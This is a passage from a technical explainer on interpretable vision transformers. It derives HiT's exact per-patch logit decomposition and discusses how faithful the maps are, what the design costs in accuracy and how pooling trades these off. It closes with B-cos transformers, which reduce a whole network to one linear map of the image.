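| MLP | $x_{l+1} = x'_l + \text{MLP}(x'_l)$, for all tokens | $x^i_{l+1} = x^i_l + \text{MLP}(x^i_l)$, for patch tokens only |

In the standard block, the MLP takes the output of attention as its input. In HiT, attention and the MLP both start from the tokens of layer *l*, and neither uses the other's output. The last block's MLP would therefore have no effect on the prediction, because no later attention layer uses the tokens it produces. Jeanneret and colleagues removed it for that reason.

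HiT-B otherwise copies the Base ViT (ViT-B), with 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 numbers per token. It has 81.8 million parameters, compared with 86.9 million for ViT-B. Nearly all of the difference comes from the missing MLP, since an MLP of this size has about 4.7 million parameters. HiT keeps almost all of ViT's matrices but changes which tokens each one processes.

HiT is much more restricted than an ordinary ViT. Information flows only from the patches to the class token, so a patch token contains nothing about its neighbours. If a cow's horn crosses the border between two patches, an ordinary ViT can combine the two halves into one token in its first layer. HiT has to process each half separately and add up the results, at least until the pooling described below.

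Patches can still affect how much weight the others get. The softmax distributes a fixed total of attention, so more for one patch means less for the rest. The class token's query also changes from layer to layer, so what the token collects in the first layer influences where it attends in the second. But in HiT these interactions affect only the coefficients $a_i^h$. Each vector that a coefficient multiplies comes from one place in the image.

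Attention with a single query also takes very little computation. A 224 × 224 image cut into patches of 8 × 8 pixels has 784 patches. For these, full attention would compute about 616,000 matching scores per head in every layer, while HiT computes 784. This makes small patches more practical, although the MLPs still have to process every patch token.

### From the sum to a map

Applying the attention line of the HiT block *L* times, from the initial class token onwards, gives

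$$x^0_L = x^0_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big(b_l + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(l,h)}\,x^i_l\,W_V^{(l,h)}W_O^{(l,h)}\Big)$$

where $b_l$ stands for the biases of the attention layer. The bias of the value vectors can go into this constant too. Attention multiplies it by weights that always sum to one, so its total is the same for every image.

With 12 layers, 12 heads and 784 patches, the formula has 112,896 patch terms. Adding up the terms of one patch over all layers and heads leaves one vector per patch. The initial class token and the biases belong to no patch, and HiT shares them out evenly:

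$$z_i = \frac1N\Big(x^0_0 + \sum_l b_l\Big) + \sum_{l,h} a_i^{(l,h)}\,x^i_l\,W_V^{(l,h)}W_O^{(l,h)}, \qquad x^0_L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

The classifier is linear, so it can act on each of these vectors separately, and the logit of class *c* is

$$s_c = w_c\cdot x^0_L + b_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\underbrace{\Big(w_c\cdot z_i + \frac{b_c}{N}\Big)}_{C_{i,c}}$$

$C_{i,c}$ is the contribution of patch *i* to class *c*. It is positive when the patch's vector points in the direction of the class's weight vector and negative when it points away. The section on attention gave a similar head formula for ordinary transformers, but that formula left out the MLP on the class token and the mixing of the patches. HiT has neither, so its formula leaves out only normalisation.

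Sharing the constants evenly adds the same amount to every patch's contribution, so it preserves the ranking of the patches but can change their signs. If the constants contribute 3.92 to the logit, each of the 784 patches receives 0.005, and a patch whose own vector contributes −0.003 to the class logit appears on the map as +0.002. This hardly matters for most pictures, but keeping the constants as a separate term is better for examining weak negative evidence.

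The vectors $z_i$ are the same for all classes, so one forward pass gives a map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with one dot product per patch and class. Subtracting the "sheep" map from the "cow" map shows which patches raised the "cow" logit more than the "sheep" logit. This is useful because a positive contribution to a logit does not always make the class more probable. A patch that adds 0.5 to the "cow" logit and 0.9 to the "sheep" logit is highlighted in the "cow" map, but it multiplies the ratio of cow's probability to sheep's by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67.

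Adding up the terms by layer instead of by patch shows how much of the logit each layer supplied. In an ordinary ViT, the layers' shares can't be separated this simply, because what the class token collects in an early layer passes through all the later MLPs.

### Pooling and the resolution of the map

HiT does not keep its small patches to the end. Jeanneret and colleagues start with patches of 8 × 8 pixels and insert pooling at layers 4 and 8, where the average of every 2 × 2 block of tokens replaces the block. If pooling takes effect after those layers, a 224 × 224 image goes through the network as follows:

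| Layers | Grid of tokens | Number of tokens | Area behind each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| 5 to 8 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 pixels |
| 9 to 12 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 pixels |

HiT therefore starts with smaller patches than the standard ViT-B/16 and ends with larger ones. Each token in its last four layers covers the area of four ViT-B/16 patches.

Pooling saves computation by reducing the number of tokens that the MLPs process per image, over the whole network, from 8,624 to 4,067. It also makes the model more accurate, presumably in part because neighbouring patches can combine only through pooling. If both halves of the horn lie in the same 2 × 2 block, the MLPs after the first pooling work on an average that includes both. But no patch token combines the two halves if the border of a 32-pixel square runs between them.

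To draw a map at the original resolution, one has to reverse the pooling. An average gives each of its four inputs the same weight, so the natural rule is to give each of the four patches a quarter of the pooled token's contribution. After two rounds of pooling, each of 16 patches gets a sixteenth. Suppose that a patch contributes 0.03 in the first four layers, that its 16-pixel square contributes 0.16 in the next four and that its 32-pixel square contributes 0.80 in the last four. The patch's total is then

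$$0.03 + \frac{0.16}{4} + \frac{0.80}{16} = 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.12$$

The map still adds up to the logit, since dividing a contribution into equal parts neither creates nor destroys any of it.

The equal split is a convention, though, and the network does not compute it. Right after the pooling, one could still work out what each of the four patches contributed to the average, because averaging is linear. But the next MLP acts on the average as a whole, so the problem of the disputed 0.2 arises again within the square. If a 32-pixel square on the cow's outline is half hide and half grass, all 16 patches get the same credit from the last four layers, and the map cannot show whether the hide, the grass or the edge between them mattered.

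How much this blurs the map depends on which layers contribute most. Jeanneret and colleagues report that the largest contributions generally come from the final layers, which have 32-pixel squares. So a HiT map may have 784 cells while most of what it shows varies only between 49 larger squares. Without pooling, each cell stands for one patch and the maps are visibly finer, but the classifier is less accurate.

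### The final normalisation

The equations above leave out normalisation, which matters only at the final step. HiT takes its hyperparameters from DeiT, a version of the vision transformer whose training recipe needs less data. DeiT normalises the class token once more before the classifier, in addition to the usual normalisation before attention and before the MLP.

Most of these steps do no harm to the sum. Normalising a patch token uses only that token's own numbers, so the token stays local. Normalising the class token before it forms a query affects only the attention weights. The last normalisation is different, because it acts on the finished sum:

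$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x - m(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the token's 768 numbers, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits by patch without difficulty. The standard deviation does not split. But it is a single number for the whole image, and once the network has computed it, one can divide every patch's vector by it:

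$$w_c\cdot\text{LN}(x^0_L) = w_c\cdot\beta + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_c\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(z_i - m(z_i))\big)}{\sigma(x^0_L)}$$

A HiT that keeps DeiT's final normalisation therefore still has an exact sum, as long as its map includes $\gamma$, the subtraction of the mean and the division by $\sigma$. A map made by multiplying the raw $z_i$ by the classifier's weights would not add up to the logit, and it could rank the patches differently, because $\gamma$ scales some of the 768 dimensions more than others.

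The drawback is that each patch's contribution is divided by $\sigma$, which depends on all the patches together. Suppose two patches supply 3 and 1 before the division and $\sigma$ is 2, so their contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. If removing the first patch lowers $\sigma$ to 0.8, the second patch's contribution rises to 1.25. The logit therefore falls by only 0.75, half of what the map credited to the first patch.

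People who study language models face the same difficulty. To split a logit into the amounts that the parts of a model added, they usually freeze the standard deviation at its measured value, which *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* calls "an imperfect approximation". Freezing it is harmless when dividing up an existing logit, but is an approximation when predicting what would happen if a part were missing. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that fine-tuning can remove these normalisations from every GPT-2 model, raising validation loss by only 0.03 for the largest. Perhaps an image classifier like HiT could also do without its last normalisation, though its attention weights would still depend on the whole image.

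### Contribution and the effect of removing a patch

HiT's equations do not support reading a patch's contribution as the amount by which the logit would fall without that patch, even though the contributions add up to the logit. This conclusion comes from the following analysis of the equations, not from Jeanneret and colleagues.

Take a HiT with one layer, one head, no biases and no normalisation, and an image of three patches. The class token gives them attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Call the amount that a patch adds to the logit per unit of weight its class value, and let the class values for "cow" be 2, −1 and 4. The logit is

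$$0.5\times2 + 0.3\times(-1) + 0.2\times4 = 1.0 - 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5$$

If we drop the first patch from the sequence, the other two weights double to 0.6 and 0.4, as in the previous section. Their contributions become −0.6 and 1.6, so the logit is now 1.0. It fell by only 0.5, although the first patch's contribution in the map was 1.0. The table repeats this calculation for each patch.

| Patch | Attention weight | Class value | Contribution | Logit without the patch | Fall in the logit |
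|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 2.57 | −1.07 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The order changes as well as the amounts. By contribution the first patch matters most, but removing the third lowers the logit further.

A short formula explains the pattern. If patch *k* has weight $a_k$ and class value $u_k$, and the logit is *s*, then removing the patch lowers the logit by

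$$s - s' = \frac{a_k\,(u_k - s)}{1 - a_k}$$

The contribution, $a_ku_k$, depends on how the patch's class value compares with zero. The effect of removing the patch depends on how that value compares with *s*, which in this small network is the weighted average of all the class values. A patch can therefore have a positive contribution and still lower the logit. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and class values of 1, 2 and 2, the first patch contributes 0.6 out of 1.4, more than either of the others, but removing it raises the logit to 2.0.

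The discrepancy is usually smaller than in the three-patch example. In a photograph with hundreds of patches, most weights are small, and much of the attention may go to patches with class values near zero, which keeps the average low. If a patch has a weight of 0.01 and a class value of 20 in an image with a logit of 2, its contribution is 0.20, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.18. The two measures differ more when a head concentrates on a few patches or when many patches carry similar evidence. Removing many patches together, as deletion tests do, also increases the difference because there is more weight to redistribute.

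Covering the patch instead of dropping it changes the logit by yet another amount. In the first example, suppose that a black square replaces the first patch, has a class value of zero and attracts a fifth of the attention that the patch did, relative to the other two. The weights are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and the logit is 0.83, a fall of 0.67. A replacement with a class value of zero lowers the logit by 1.0 only if it attracts exactly as much attention as the original. The patch's contribution therefore corresponds to an intervention inside the network that sets the patch's value vector to zero and keeps all attention weights fixed.

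In BagNet, each square's coefficient is a constant, so setting one square's class score to zero lowers the logit by exactly that square's contribution. Blacking out the square's pixels can change the logit by a different amount, because BagNet's squares overlap and the same pixels affect several of them. HiT lacks this exact correspondence because its coefficients vary with the image, which lets it give more weight to some patches than others.

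With more than one layer, a patch can also affect the prediction by redirecting attention in later layers. Suppose the class token attends to a horn in the first layer, which adds only 0.1 to the logit for "cow" but changes the class token's next query. In the second layer, the class token then gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch of hide, whose class value is 5, and 0.2 to grass, whose class value is zero. The hide contributes 4.0, so the logit is 4.1. Without the horn, the second-layer weights would be swapped, the hide would contribute 1.0, and the logit would be 3.1 lower, yet the map attributes only 0.1 to the horn.

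The map is arguably right to highlight the hide, since the vector that raised the logit came from there. But this kind of attribution would not help the auditor of the chest X-ray model much. If a drain tube causes the class token to attend to lung tissue that it would otherwise have given little weight, the map highlights the tissue and leaves the tube nearly dark, even though the diagnosis depends on the tube. HiT's map includes the value vectors, which a heat map of attention weights leaves out, but it doesn't show what produced those weights.

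The auditor can directly compute the effect of removing a patch, and with HiT this takes unusually little computation. In an ordinary ViT, dropping one patch changes every other token, so each removal requires another run of the network. In a HiT without pooling, the other patch tokens stay unchanged, so the auditor can store their keys and values and recompute only the class token. For a Base-size model with 784 patches, that takes roughly 29 million multiplications, compared with about 52 billion for the full forward pass. Removing all 784 patches one at a time would therefore take less than half as many multiplications as the original prediction. With pooling, the same method works for whole 32-pixel squares, of which a 224 × 224 image has 49.

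## How faithful are HiT's maps, and how much accuracy does the design cost?

HiT's contributions add up to the logit by construction, but it is an open question whether ranking patches by contribution predicts what happens when patches are removed. The equations don't guarantee this, because removing a patch shifts attention to the others. Nearly all the evidence comes from Jeanneret and colleagues, who presented HiT at a workshop of CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. They list no later work on their project page, and no independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

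### Three maps of the same network

The fairest test compares different maps for one trained network. Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's built-in map with an adapted attention rollout and with Grad-CAM, running insertion and deletion once with zeros as the fill and once with a blurred image. All three maps explain the same probabilities, so the raw areas are comparable. They tested on ImageNet and on five datasets whose classes are harder to tell apart: 200 bird species (CUB), 196 car models, 120 dog breeds, 100 aircraft types and 37 pet breeds. Each cell of the table lists the built-in map first, then rollout, then Grad-CAM.

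| Dataset | Insertion, zeros (higher is better) | Deletion, zeros (lower is better) | Insertion, blur | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.57 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.12 / 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CUB | 0.36 / 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.06 / 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Cars | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.09 / 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.61 / 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.26 |
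| Dogs | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.35 / 0.31 |
| Aircraft | 0.60 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.20 / 0.19 |
| Pets | 0.67 / 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.18 / 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.32 |

HiT's built-in map beats its rivals in 46 of 48 comparisons and ties in one. It loses only to rollout on CUB, scoring 0.36 against 0.47 for insertion with zeros. This result may be a misprint, because rollout has the same two values on CUB, 0.47 and 0.19, for both fills, which happens nowhere else in the table. Jeanneret and colleagues also write that HiT's maps beat rollout on every dataset.

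HiT's lead over Grad-CAM is small, averaging 0.06 for insertion with zeros and 0.03 with blur. The results have no error bars, so the 0.01 lead on dogs means little. Jeanneret and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as comparable to the built-in map on every dataset except ImageNet. They suspect this is because Grad-CAM uses only the final layer's tokens, which contribute the most on the other datasets but not on ImageNet.

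The comparison with rollout bears on the dispute about attention. HiT doesn't mix information between patches, so rollout has no mixing to trace, and the adapted version amounts to the class token's mean attention. The built-in map uses the same attention weights but also includes the value vectors and the classifier. The gap on ImageNet, 0.57 against 0.40, therefore gives a rough idea of how much leaving those out worsens a ranking. In an ordinary ViT, part of such a gap could arise because rollout traces the mixing incorrectly.

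Jeanneret and colleagues do not report a score for a random ranking of patches, so readers cannot tell how close to 0.57 such a ranking would come.

### Comparisons with other architectures

Jeanneret and colleagues also compared HiT with other transformers, using the blurred fill and areas normalised for differences in calibration. On ImageNet, they tested it against a B-cos transformer (whose layers let the whole network be summarised as a linear map of the image), A-ViT, and DeiT-B explained by rollout and by Grad-CAM. On CUB, they added ProtoPFormer, which classifies birds by comparing image parts with learned prototypes. They report that HiT outperformed the other interpretable designs.

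This is weaker evidence than the test on one network, partly because two of the rival maps are poor substitutes for an explanation. To save computation, A-ViT adds up a halting score for each token across layers and discards the token when the total reaches a threshold. Jeanneret and colleagues used the layer at which A-ViT discarded a token as that token's importance. With 12 layers there are at most 12 different values for 196 patches, so many patches tie. Sorting the ties would have favoured the top left corner of the image, so they added a little random noise, which makes much of A-ViT's order random. The layer also shows only how long the network kept a token, and a token kept to the end may count against the predicted class.

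The evaluation of ProtoPFormer relied on the rollout map that the model uses to filter out irrelevant tokens. This tests the filter but not the prototypes, which are the explanation ProtoPFormer was built to give. ProtoPFormer's tokens may also contain evidence from outside the region shown. *Keeping Parts Honest* defines an attribution as region-faithful if the evidence credited to a region is computed from that region alone. HiT without pooling meets this standard for the vectors it adds up, but not for the attention weights that multiply them.

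The networks also respond differently to the test. When half of the patches are still blurred, every token in a DeiT contains information from blurred patches after the first attention layer. In a HiT without pooling, the tokens of the restored patches are identical to those of the intact photograph, and only the attention weights differ. With pooling, the same holds for every 32-pixel square that is completely restored. HiT's probability may therefore recover earlier because the network is less affected by missing detail, even if its map ranks the patches no better than DeiT's. This is an advantage for an auditor, since erasure tests disturb HiT less, but it also means that the normalised areas measure the network and the map together.

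### Randomisation, location and layers

HiT also passed the randomisation test. When Jeanneret and colleagues randomised only the classifier, the absolute correlation between the old and new maps fell below 0.5 for both ranks and values. Both correlations then stayed roughly level as they randomised deeper into the network.

HiT was almost certain to pass this test. Each contribution is $w_c\cdot z_i$ plus a constant, so replacing the class's weight vector $w_c$ directly changes every entry of the map. The correlation may not fall to zero, because patches with long vectors $z_i$ tend to get large contributions, positive or negative, from almost any weight vector. A map with all its signs reversed also counts as similar to the original, because the test uses absolute correlations.

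The next check was whether the centre of mass of HiT's map fell inside the bird's bounding box, which it did for 93.4% of the CUB test images. Jeanneret and colleagues take this as strong support for their observation that HiT uses features of the object whether or not its prediction is correct, but the support is weaker than they suggest because the figure is hard to interpret without the score of a uniform map. A uniform map has its centre of mass in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to place the bird, and so does a map with one bright spot at the left edge and another at the right.

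Jeanneret and colleagues found that HiT's errors generally involved classes with similar features, and they acknowledge that a map cannot identify those features. If HiT mistakes one species of sparrow for another and the map peaks on the head, the cause could be the colour of the crown, a stripe above the eye or the shape of the beak. Comparing the maps for the two species narrows down the location but still doesn't identify the feature. All heat maps have this limitation, but it matters more for telling similar species apart than for recognising a cow in a pasture, where the location is often enough to show that the model relied on the background.

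A test of the layers is more informative, because it checks whether contributions predict changes in accuracy. Jeanneret and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy while leaving out one layer at a time, keeping only one layer, and removing or adding layers cumulatively. The changes in accuracy agreed with the layers' contributions. This supports the decomposition, though only for whole layers averaged over many images. The same test could be run on single patches, since HiT makes their removal easy to compute.

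The insertion and deletion curves also provide some evidence that the signs in HiT's maps are right. The probability of the predicted class falls towards the end of the insertion curves, as the lowest-ranked patches return, and rises towards the end of the deletion curves, as those patches disappear. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute both changes to patches that count against the prediction. A faithful signed map should produce this pattern because it ranks patches with negative contributions last.

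### The loss of accuracy

The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. B and S stand for the Base and Small model sizes. DeiT3 is a later training recipe for the same kind of network as DeiT. ProtoPFormer's developers reported the figures for that model.

| Dataset | HiT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT3-B | HiT-S | DeiT-S | DeiT3-S | ProtoPFormer-S |
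|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.0 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 | – |
| CUB | 79.0 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| Dogs | 86.8 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Cars | 86.2 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 90.9 |
| Aircraft | 79.8 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 | – |
| Pets | 88.6 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 88.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 | – |

HiT-B's accuracy on ImageNet is 6.1 points below DeiT-B's and 8.6 below DeiT3-B's. HiT-S is 8.4 points below DeiT-S and 10.0 below DeiT3-S. DeiT3 is the closer comparison in one respect, because Jeanneret and colleagues trained HiT with DeiT3's code, although they changed the loss and some of the regularisation.

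Jeanneret and colleagues describe HiT's drop in accuracy both as "a clear performance loss" and as not significant. The first description seems more accurate. HiT-B makes about a third more errors than DeiT-B on ImageNet and about twice as many on the dog and car datasets. On the pet dataset, its error rate is 11.4%, compared with 4.9% for DeiT-B. HiT-B is also less accurate on ImageNet than DeiT-S, which has about a quarter as many parameters.

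HiT is slightly more accurate than B-cos on ImageNet, by 0.6 points at the Base size, where B-cos reached 74.4%, and by 2.2 points at the Small size, where B-cos reached 69.2%. The Small A-ViT reached 78.6%, 7.2 points above HiT-S. A model that offers its own explanations need not lose accuracy, since ProtoPFormer beats even DeiT-S on CUB and is 8.8 points ahead of HiT-S there. But ProtoPFormer keeps the ordinary exchange of information between patches, which HiT gives up so that each contribution can be traced to a known place in the image.

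### What pooling contributes

Jeanneret and colleagues also trained versions of HiT without pooling, in which neighbouring patches never combine. In each table cell, the first value is for HiT with pooling and the second is for HiT without it. The areas are for the built-in map with the blurred fill.

| Dataset | Insertion | Deletion | Accuracy, HiT-B | Accuracy, HiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.16 | 75.0 → 71.5 | 71.4 → 67.8 |
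| CUB | 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.14 → 0.11 | 79.0 → 76.3 | 76.1 → 76.1 |
| Cars | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 86.2 → 84.7 | 85.2 → 83.9 |
| Dogs | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.18 | 86.8 → 80.2 | 80.3 → 77.1 |

Jeanneret and colleagues do not state whether the areas belong to HiT-B or HiT-S. The omission matters little on ImageNet, because removing pooling lowers accuracy by about three and a half points at either size. Their supplement gives HiT-S 67.3% without pooling instead of 67.8%, which would make its loss about four points. On dogs, the loss is 6.6 points for HiT-B and 3.2 for HiT-S, so the trade-off there depends on model size.

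These are raw areas from different networks, so differences in confidence could distort them, but confidence alone doesn't explain the improvement. Lower confidence tends to reduce both areas, whereas the version without pooling has a larger insertion area and a smaller deletion area on three of the four datasets. The normalised curves also favour this version. It probably does better because each contribution now describes a single 8-pixel patch.

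Removing pooling also tests whether the built-in map beats Grad-CAM only because it is finer. With pooling, Grad-CAM has only the last layer's 7 × 7 grid, while the built-in map adds finer detail from earlier layers. Without pooling, both have 28 × 28 cells, yet the gap widens. Insertion scores on ImageNet with zeros are 0.65 for the built-in map, 0.39 for rollout and 0.36 for Grad-CAM, so resolution can't be the main reason for the built-in map's lead. Without pooling, HiT draws about equally on its last three layers, and Grad-CAM covers only one of them.

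### Training and communication between patches

Part of the accuracy gap may come from training. The ImageNet results below compare models that differ in pooling, loss and number of epochs (passes through the training data).

| Model | Pooling | Loss | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-S | none | cross-entropy | 300 | 65.6 |
| HiT-S | none | cross-entropy | 600 | 67.8 |
| HiT-S | 2 × 2 average | cross-entropy | 300 | 69.3 |
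| HiT-S | 2 × 2 average | cross-entropy | 600 | 71.4 |
| HiT-S | none | binary cross-entropy | 400 | 59.9 |
| HiT-S | none | binary cross-entropy | 800 | 62.6 |
| HiT-s18 | 2 × 2 average | cross-entropy | 300 | 65.6 |
| HiT-s18 | 2 × 2 average | cross-entropy | 600 | 69.3 |
| HiT-s18 | 3 × 3 convolution | cross-entropy | 300 | 75.9 |

Doubling the training time raises the accuracy of HiT-S with pooling by 2.1 points, and Jeanneret and colleagues believe that HiT had not yet converged. They also lacked the computing power to search training settings thoroughly. Such a search could matter because settings that suit similar models may not suit HiT. For example, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, helps DeiT3 but makes HiT much worse. Longer training alone is still unlikely to bring HiT-S up to the accuracy of DeiT-S. Even if every further doubling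 added another 2.1 points, HiT-S would need four more doublings, or 9,600 epochs.

Accuracy improves most when patches can exchange information. HiT-s18 follows the layout of IdentityFormer, a network whose blocks also process each token separately. Jeanneret and colleagues replaced HiT-s18's average pooling with IdentityFormer's pooling, a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of two. With 300 epochs of training, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, higher than HiT-B's accuracy after 600 epochs.

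The convolution has two advantages over the average. It has separate weights for each of its nine positions, so it can distinguish a horn on the left of a head from one on the right, while averaging loses any arrangement that the position embeddings don't preserve. Its windows also overlap. After two convolutions, each token depends on a square 7 patches wide, but neighbouring tokens are only 4 patches apart, so their squares share a strip 3 patches wide. Two rounds of averaging give separate squares 4 patches wide. Jeanneret and colleagues reject the convolution for HiT because the overlap prevents a token's contribution from being assigned to a square of its own. The convolution also adds learned weights that averaging doesn't have, so communication may not account for all of the 10.3 points.

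*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) provides separate evidence on this point, though it does not replicate HiT. The experiments used ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers of three heads each, on 100 ImageNet classes. The classifier read the average of the patch tokens instead of a class token. Accuracy was 78.2% for the unmodified network and 69.2% with the attention blocks removed, so that no patch received information from another. Both figures are averages over three training runs and vary by about 0.3 points.

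Removing the attention blocks also removes their parameters, but Murphy trained a series of networks between these extremes that keep them. Each head's output passes through a noisy channel, and the training loss includes a price for the information sent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta\sum_{l,i}\text{KL}_{l,i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\text{KL}_{l,i}$ is an upper bound on the information that attention writes to patch *i* in layer *l*, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the information penalty. Accuracy rose smoothly as $\beta$ decreased and more information flowed. About one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches added one to two points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more, so a very small amount of communication recovered three or four of the nine points. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the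 logarithm of the information, so each further point required several times as much information.

Murphy also found that, without attention, the patches of one image often favoured an effective number of more than 50 classes, with each class weighted by its share of the patches. The logits of individual patches spanned a range of 100 or more. A correct prediction can therefore be a small sum left after large positive and negative logits mostly cancel. If HiT behaves similarly, a single bright patch on its map explains little of the prediction unless the negative patches are also considered. HiT's attention may reduce the problem by giving unreliable patches little weight, but nobody appears to have measured this.

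Murphy's results suggest that a design between HiT and an ordinary transformer could regain some accuracy by letting patches exchange a small, measured amount of information. A patch's contribution would then no longer depend on that patch alone, but the developer would have an upper bound on how much information the patches had exchanged.

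## Can a whole transformer be summarised as one linear map of the image?

HiT's patches never exchange information, so each term of its sum comes from a known place in the image, but this design lowers accuracy. B-cos transformers allow full attention between patches and still divide the class score among the pixels. For any one image, each of their layers acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives a single linear map from the pixels to the class scores.

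*B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced the method for convolutional networks. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) extended it to transformers that take their input from a fixed convolutional network. Böhle, Singh and colleagues then trained complete B-cos transformers on ImageNet in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023; journal version 2024).

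### The B-cos unit

An ordinary neuron computes the dot product of its weight vector *w* and its input *x*. A B-cos unit first scales the weight vector to length one, written $\hat w$, and then multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w\cdot x)\,\times\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The exponent *B* sets how strongly a poor match reduces the output. With $B=1$ the unit is an ordinary dot product, and most B-cos networks use $B=2$. Take $B=2$, the input (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weight (1, 0). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is $3\times0.6 = 1.8$. The weight (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so the output is $5\times1 = 5$, the most that any B-cos unit can produce for this input. Training can increase an ordinary neuron's output by lengthening its weight vector,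 but it can increase a B-cos unit's output for a given input only by turning the vector towards that input.

The unit is nonlinear because the cosine changes with the input, but for this input the cosine is 0.6. Multiplying the weight by 0.6 gives (0.6, 0), whose dot product with (3, 4) is again 1.8. A layer of such units therefore multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the scaled weight vectors. Böhle and colleagues call a layer dynamic linear if this matrix depends on the input.

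### From layers to one matrix

Suppose that the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second layer has one unit with weight (0.6, 0.8). For the input (3, 4), the first layer outputs 1.8 and 3.2. The second unit's dot product with these is 3.64 and its cosine about 0.99, so it outputs 3.61. Multiplying the scaled weights of the two layers gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.595 & 0.793\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.357 & 0.634\end{pmatrix}$$

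and the product of this row with the input is $0.357\times3 + 0.634\times4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61$. The two inputs thus contribute 1.07 and 2.54.

Attention fits this scheme because, with its weights fixed, it only takes weighted sums of the value vectors. A skip connection adds the identity matrix, and normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is fixed for this image. For a transformer of *L* blocks, the product is

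$$W(x) = W^{\text{class}}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L} W_l^{\text{MLP}}\,W_l^{\text{att}}\Big)W^{\text{tokens}}, \qquad f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

where each matrix depends on the image *x*, and later blocks stand further to the left. Multiplying the row for class *c* by the pixels, entry by entry, gives each pixel's contribution to that class's logit. Adding up the pixels of a patch gives the patch's contribution.

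*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* points out that attention rollout is the same product, but with the MLPs, the tokenisation and the classifier in effect replaced by identity matrices. The full product includes these components, so its map can differ between classes and contain negative values.

The sum is exact only if every part of the score comes from the pixels, so B-cos networks have no bias terms inside their layers. When Böhle and colleagues left biases in small B-cos networks, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores in some of the networks.

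Position embeddings cause the same problem in transformers, because the network adds them to the tokens regardless of what the image shows. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the pixel contributions of their ViTs are therefore incomplete, though they found that this did not harm the maps. Strictly, the logit is $W(x)x$ plus a contribution from the embeddings, which one could compute with the same matrices and report separately. The earlier transformers avoided the problem by multiplying the attention weights by learned factors for each pair of positions, which changes the matrix but adds nothing to the tokens.

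### Why the matrix resembles the image

An ordinary ReLU network also applies one linear map to each image, plus a bias term. It computes $W(x)x + b(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the gradient and $b(x)$ collects the biases. Input × gradient is therefore as exact for this network, apart from the biases, as the built-in map is for a B-cos network. The resulting map looks like noise because nothing in training makes the weights resemble the input. For example, a neuron with weights (10, −7) turns the input (3, 4) into $30-28 = 2$, so each contribution is about fifteen times as large as the output, and the two mostly cancel. A linear classifier may also need weights that cancel out the background, and these weights do not look like the object.

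In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on grids of photographs. For a standard ResNet-18, 21.4% of the positive contributions fell on the photograph of the right class, compared with 87.4% for the B-cos version.

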